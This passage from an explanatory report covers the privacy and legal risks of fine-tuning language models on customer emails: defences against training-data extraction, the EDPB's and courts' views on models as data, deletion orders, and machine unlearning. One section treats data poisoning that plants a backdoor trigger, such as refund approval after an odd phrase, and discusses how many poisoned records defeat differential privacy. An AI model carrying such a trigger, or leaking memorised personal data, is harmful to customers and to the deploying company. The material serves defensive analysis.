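A method from February 2026 offers a guarantee against extraction with almost no loss of quality (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*). It splits the private data in half and fine-tunes a separate model on each half. Each secret must appear in only one half. To answer a question, the system combines the two models' predictions so that a token gets a high combined score only if it scores highly in both models.

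Suppose the next token is a digit. The first model has memorised the record and gives 0 a probability of 91% and every other digit 1%. The second was not trained on the record and gives each digit 10%. The method divides each probability by the geometric mean of that model's probabilities, which turns the first model's figures into 58 for the digit 0 and 0.64 for the others, and all the second model's figures into 1. It then keeps the smaller of the two figures for each digit and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The memorised digit gets a probability of 15%, compared with 53% under an older method that works on the raw probabilities. The full system also replaces each model's figures with the base model's for all but the ten most important tokens.

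The researchers tested the combined system on invented names paired with ten-digit identity numbers, training for 50 passes over the data to encourage memorisation. An unprotected model output 73% of the numbers in full, while the combined system output fewer than 0.1%. The combined system also predicted the next token in unseen text slightly more accurately than a single model trained on half the data. Some leakage remained, as a token-by-token attack still worked better on abstracts of mathematics papers than on unseen text.

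The guarantee limits how much a record's presence in the training data can raise the probability of each token. For rare tokens, the limit is a factor of about 1.05 multiplied by a second factor, which Segal and colleagues expect to be small but don't prove is small. Leaving out the second factor, the limit compounds to about 1.7 over a ten-token secret, compared with the factor of 2,981 that ε = 8 allows.

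However, the guarantee covers only the combined output. Each of the two models may have memorised its half of the data in full, so the guarantee doesn't protect against a thief who copies their weights, as the Fireworks intruders might have done. The system also has to run three models for every answer.

| Measure | Formal guarantee | If someone steals the weights | If several customers' records contain the secret |
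| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removing duplicates | None | Still helps | Misses reworded copies |
| Redaction | None | Still helps | Helps wherever the tagger finds it |
| Two models that must agree | On each token of the output | Fails | Fails if both halves contain it |
| Differential privacy per message | On the effect of one message | Holds | Weakens with every message |
| Differential privacy per customer | On all of one customer's messages | Holds | Weakens with every customer |

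For most companies, the sensible order is to redact, remove repeated secrets and then test for leaks. Differential privacy is worth its drawbacks when there are many very sensitive records and the task doesn't depend on rare facts.

### One poisoned record and 250

Differential privacy limits the effect of each training record, including a poisoned one. Suppose that training without any poison has a 0.01% chance of producing a model that approves refunds after a certain odd phrase. At ε = 2, one poisoned email can raise that chance to at most about 0.07%, ignoring δ.

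With *k* poisoned emails, the factor is *e*^(*k*ε). Four emails raise the limit to 30%, and five raise it above 100%, where it rules nothing out. For the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used, the factor is *e*^500. Restoring the 0.07% limit against 250 poisoned emails would require an ε of 0.008, and a model trained with so small an ε would learn almost nothing from the rest of the archive either.

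The attack could still fail in practice, just as the canaries with 50 copies stayed hidden. But noise strong enough to hide 250 poisoned emails would also hide 250 genuine emails about a rare fault, because the algorithm treats both the same way.

This protection also depends on what counts as a record. If the company protects each customer instead of each message, 250 emails from one account count as a single record, and the 0.07% limit applies to all of them together. An attacker would then need five accounts to exceed it.

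## When the law treats a trained model as holding its training data

A company that trains a model on its customers' emails and then deletes the emails may still hold personal data, because EU data protection law can apply to the model itself. Whether it does depends mainly on how easily someone could extract the customers' details from the model. Courts in copyright cases have faced a similar question about song lyrics and photographs and reached opposite answers. The US Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to delete models without needing to decide whether the models held their training data.

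### The European test for an anonymous model

The GDPR covers information about identifiable people but not anonymous information. The Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities, whether an AI model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB answered that such models are not always anonymous and that regulators must judge each one separately.

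A model is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant for every person in the training data. One is that someone with direct access to the model extracts personal data from it. The other is that someone obtains personal data by querying the model, even by accident. Regulators must consider every means reasonably likely to be used by the company or anyone else, including people who were never supposed to have the model. A company therefore can't pass the test just by limiting users to a chat window.

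A model does not count as anonymous if it is designed to output personal data about the people whose data it was trained on. The EDPB gives the example of a model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to imitate that person's voice. The same would apply to a support assistant trained to recite customers' addresses from memory.

For other models, regulators look at the company's evidence. A company that has fine-tuned a model on 50,000 support emails might have to show:

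- why it chose those emails, and what personal data it removed or replaced before training;
- how it limited memorisation during training, for example with differential privacy;
- which filters it put on the model's answers, though these don't protect against someone who has the weights;
- who attacked the model to test it, when, by what methods and with what results;
- how the amount of training data compares with the number of weights.

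The last item can look bad for fine-tuning. If each email has 200 tokens, the archive has 10 million. An adapter of half a gigabyte, at two bytes per weight, has 250 million weights, or 25 for every token. That ratio gives a regulator a reason to ask for extraction tests, though it doesn't prove that the adapter memorised anything. Testing the model record by record would supply much of the evidence, but the EDPB warns that passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks it covered. A company that can't document its claim may breach the GDPR's accountability rule for that reason alone.

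### Applying it to customer emails

Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* of July 2026, a dataset counts as anonymous only if the protection works for everyone in it. If the email model reveals one customer's phone number but protects the other 49,999 customers, it still isn't anonymous, because nobody can separate that customer's part of the weights from the rest.

The attacker must also be able to rely on the answer. In one of the guidelines' examples, someone infers the salaries of a company's employees but gets only one right and can't tell which, so this doesn't count as identification. An attacker who extracts a mixture of real and invented phone numbers may be in the same position. But the experiments on the Enron emails showed that a model's probabilities often separate the real numbers from the false ones, so a company shouldn't rely too heavily on this argument.

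The guidelines also offer a way to decide whether an inference comes from a particular person's data. They compare the result of processing the full dataset with the result of processing it without any of that person's data. If an inference about the person works equally well with both, it comes from general knowledge and not from their records. Differential privacy makes the same comparison. For example, a support model passes this test if it can derive a customer's email address from the company's usual format, but fails if it can produce the address only after training on that customer's complaint.

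When a provider fine-tunes a model on a company's instructions, the European Data Protection Board judges whether the data is personal from the company's position. The provider therefore can't call customer emails anonymous just because it doesn't know who the customers are.

A model fine-tuned on lightly cleaned customer emails will probably fail the test for anonymity, and the company should treat the model as personal data. The company then needs a legal basis for keeping and using the model, and has to secure it and answer customers' requests about it. Thorough redaction, removal of duplicates and strict differential privacy might support a claim of anonymity. An internal model may need less testing than a public one, but the company still has to consider rogue employees and thieves.

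### Hamburg's contrary view

Five months before the Opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that language models store no personal data. Its main reason was that a model breaks text into tokens. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model learns only how such fragments relate to one another. None of them points to a person the way a vehicle identification number points to a car and its owner.

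The argument that a model holds no personal data because its small units refer to nobody is weak. A spreadsheet of customer details on a disk is also made of such units, and it is personal data because software can put them back together. A model that outputs a customer's full phone number when given the right opening words does much the same.

The HmbBfDI has a better argument, based on the effort needed to extract the data. Under EU case law, a way of identifying someone doesn't count when deciding whether data is personal if it is illegal or takes disproportionate time and money. The authority acknowledges that fine-tuned models sometimes reproduce training data, but argues that extracting it takes expertise and may break German law, and that confirming the result usually requires the original training data.

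That is fair for a stranger with only a chat window, but less so for a former employee who has half of an email thread. Costs are also falling, and in its 2026 guidelines the EDPB expects AI agents to reduce them further. The EDPB assumes that people obey the law unless there is evidence otherwise, such as earlier thefts from comparable systems. After the Fireworks breach, a company that trains through a supplier would struggle to dismiss theft as unrealistic.

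The two views differ more over the finished model than over fine-tuning. Hamburg also requires a legal basis for training on personal data, and recommends using as little of it as possible and preferring synthetic text. But it would let a company store the model without applying the GDPR to it, and would limit a customer's right to erasure to the system's inputs and outputs.

Regulators have since moved closer to the EDPB. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), stated that language models can reproduce personal information verbatim. France's regulator, the CNIL (2025), advised that the GDPR often applies to models trained on personal data because they can memorise it. In the UK, the Information Commission published its expectations for developers of generative AI in October 2026. Jameson finds in *Mind the gap* that these expectations are broadly in line with the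 EU's but differ in practical detail and documentation.

The most useful guidance for fine-tuning comes from the French regulator, the CNIL. Its *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) lists fine-tuning on personal data as a sign that a model may need attack tests. In its example, a hospital fine-tunes a model on medical reports, and simple questions then extract personal data from the public text the model was trained on earlier. The hospital can assume that patients' records would be extracted as easily, or test this with stronger attacks. The CNIL also accepts that a system with strong access controls and filters may fall outside the GDPR even when the model inside it does not. If someone extracts personal data and this puts people at risk, the provider has 72 hours to notify the regulator, which may require it to retrain or withdraw the model.

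### When the training data was unlawful

If a company had no legal basis for training on the emails, a regulator can fine it, restrict its use of the data or order it to delete the unlawful part of the dataset. If that part can't be deleted separately, the EDPB says the regulator may order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. The order has to be proportionate, so a regulator may accept retraining instead.

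If a model still holds personal data, unlawful training can make the company's later use of it unlawful too. Another company that acquires the model has to make reasonable checks, such as whether the data came from a breach or whether a court has already found an infringement. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its later operation, though regulators can still act against the training. Hamburg is more lenient, holding only the developer responsible for unlawful training.

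### Copies in the weights: Munich and London

Two courts ruled a week apart in November 2025 on whether a model's weights contain copies of copyrighted works. In Munich, the music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over song lyrics by nine well-known German authors, which ChatGPT reproduced in large part after simple requests. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court treated both the lyrics memorised in the model and the lyrics in its answers as reproductions.

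OpenAI relied on an exception that allows copying for text and data mining. The court accepted that the exception can cover preparing a training set, but held that it does not cover memorisation, which leaves a lasting copy in the model. The probabilities of the memorised tokens were "often close to 100%", according to a passage quoted in *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, from the law publisher Mondaq. According to the law firm CMS, the court held OpenAI responsible for the answers and rejected its argument that users were responsible.

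In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, claiming among other things that the model itself was an infringing copy. The High Court rejected that claim because the model's weights do not store the pictures, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich*. Getty won only a limited trademark claim over watermarks that appeared in generated images. The judgment did not settle whether training in the UK on copyrighted works would infringe copyright.

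The facts explain part of the difference. GEMA could show that the model reproduced particular lyrics almost word for word, and popular lyrics appear on many web pages. The London court found that Stable Diffusion didn't store Getty's works. The same model can memorise a text repeated in its training data and retain almost nothing of one that appeared once, so a single answer to whether its weights contain copies would be wrong for some of that data.

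The courts also disagree about the law, and neither ruling is final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists OpenAI's appeal as pending at Munich's higher regional court, and Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025. The Munich court has since repeated its view in GEMA's case against Suno, an AI music generation company. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but still holds a copy. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that Suno must pay damages.

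A company that fine-tunes on licensed manuals, news reports or a client's documents could face the same question. The law firm Härting warns in *GEMA wins against OpenAI strengthening copyright in the age of AI* that rights holders can also bring claims against companies that use AI systems. But copyright and data protection don't cover the same leaks. A model that paraphrases a customer's medical complaint may reveal personal data without copying any of the wording.

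### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and several of its settlements have required companies to delete models. One example is its 2021 order against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever and used face recognition to group pictures of the same person. The FTC alleged that Everalbum told users it would not do this without their agreement, but switched it on by default for most of them. The FTC also alleged that the company used faces from users' photos to develop face recognition technology that it sold to businesses, and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts.

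Everalbum had to delete those photos, the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without consent, and any face recognition models or algorithms developed with users' photos. The FTC didn't have to prove that anyone could recover a photo from a model. The order took away what the company had gained from the data, so it applied even to models that had memorised nothing. Everalbum settled, so the case didn't test in court how far the FTC's power extends.

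A company may fine-tune a model on data it collected for another purpose. If it told customers that it would use their emails only to reply to them, fine-tuning on those emails would make that statement false, even with differential privacy.

### Trade secrets and suppliers

Trade-secret law may protect a formula, a price list or source code, which personal data rules don't. In the United States, the owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, and the information must have value because others don't know it. EU law similarly requires reasonable steps to keep it secret.

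A trade secret normally stays protected when its owner sends it to a fine-tuning provider that has to keep it confidential. But a court would also look at what the owner did, and a confidentiality clause may not be enough if the owner also handed over a permanent key to its whole archive. Keys that expire, limits on who can read the files, and deletion after training help to show reasonable care and make theft harder. A theft alone doesn't prove that the measures were unreasonable, but a secret that becomes generally known loses its protection.

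US and EU law both let people learn secrets by lawfully examining a product. If a company trains a public chatbot on its unpublished price formula, a competitor who gets the formula by asking the chatbot ordinary questions could argue that they learned it lawfully. A competitor who used a stolen password would have a much weaker case. The safest course is to keep valuable secrets out of any model that outsiders can query.

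### The EU's rule on data poisoning

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change how they behave. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on confidentiality and poisoning of the training data or of pre-trained components, such as a downloaded base model. The article doesn't set a number of poisoned examples that a system must withstand, and no single number would suit every backdoor.

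The duty falls on the provider of the high-risk system, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A company that fine-tunes a model to rank job applicants for its own recruitment can therefore be a provider. A model that only drafts replies about late parcels is not normally high-risk, so Article 15 wouldn't apply to it.

These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Until then, poisoned data can still put an organisation in breach of other duties, including the GDPR's security rules if the poisoning makes a model leak personal data.

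### Removing one person from a trained model

Suppose Maria asks the company to erase her emails. The company can easily delete them from the archive, but the model may still hold her phone number. CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights* explains that people can exercise their rights over a model as well as its training data, unless the model is anonymous. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* acknowledges that these rights are unusually difficult to exercise over models, and lets disproportionate cost and complexity count in deciding what a company must do.

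The most reliable method is to delete Maria's data and retrain from the base model. The new model can't have learned anything from the deleted emails, but it can still learn her number from a colleague's reply that quotes it or from the old model's logs, so the company has to search for those too. It must also delete old checkpoints. Retraining a small adapter may cost little, but retraining a model like Thomson Reuters', whose final run cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, would be unrealistic after every request.

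Retraining only part of the system costs less. In a design called SISA, the company divides its data into separate groups, trains a model on each and combines their answers. If there are ten equal groups and all of Maria's emails are in one, the company retrains one model and does a tenth of the work. The saving shrinks when requests arrive together. The expected number of groups that *k* requests from randomly chosen customers affect is

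10 × (1 − 0.9ᵏ).

Ten requests affect about 6.5 groups on average, and 30 affect about 9.6, so the company would retrain almost everything. Each model is also trained on less data, and running ten models costs more. Training adapters on separate sets of documents similarly lets the company replace only the affected part.

Approximate unlearning changes the existing model instead. A simple version reverses ordinary training on Maria's emails while continuing it on other text:

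*W* ← *W* + *η*∇*L*(Maria's emails) − *ηλ*∇*L*(other emails).

Here *L* is the loss, ∇*L* is its gradient and *λ* sets how strongly the method protects the model's other abilities. The update makes the model less likely to produce Maria's emails, but doesn't guarantee that the updated model matches one that was never trained on them.

Recent evidence on whether the data stays hidden is mixed. In a 2025 ICLR paper, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's usefulness left an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge in place. Storing the weights at 4-bit precision raised this to 83%. Unlearning often changes each weight only slightly, and rounding can undo the change. For example, if the nearest available values are 0.40 and 0.50, an original weight of 0.431 and an unlearned weight of 0.436 both become 0.40.

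At the same conference, Hu, Fu, Wu and Smith showed that a little further training on loosely related text could also make a model reproduce data it had supposedly unlearned. After training on general facts about Harry Potter, a model reproduced passages from the novels.

Two 2026 studies described earlier are more encouraging. The attack that recovered forgotten Enron addresses hardly worked after explicit unlearning. On the German hospital records, unlearning reversed most of the rise in correctly extracted names, but it did not reverse every kind of leak. Attackers can also use unlearning to make a model leak more, so a supplier's statement that it has applied unlearning is not by itself evidence of privacy.

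To meet Maria's request, retraining the adapter is the better choice if the company can afford it. If it can't retrain immediately, it could block her details in the model's answers and leave her emails out of the next scheduled run, though the block won't protect her details if someone steals the weights. A company that relies on unlearning should repeat its extraction tests at the numerical precision it uses in service and after any further fine-tuning. The EDPB also suggests leaving a reasonable interval between collecting data and training on it, so people can object while their records are still easy to delete.
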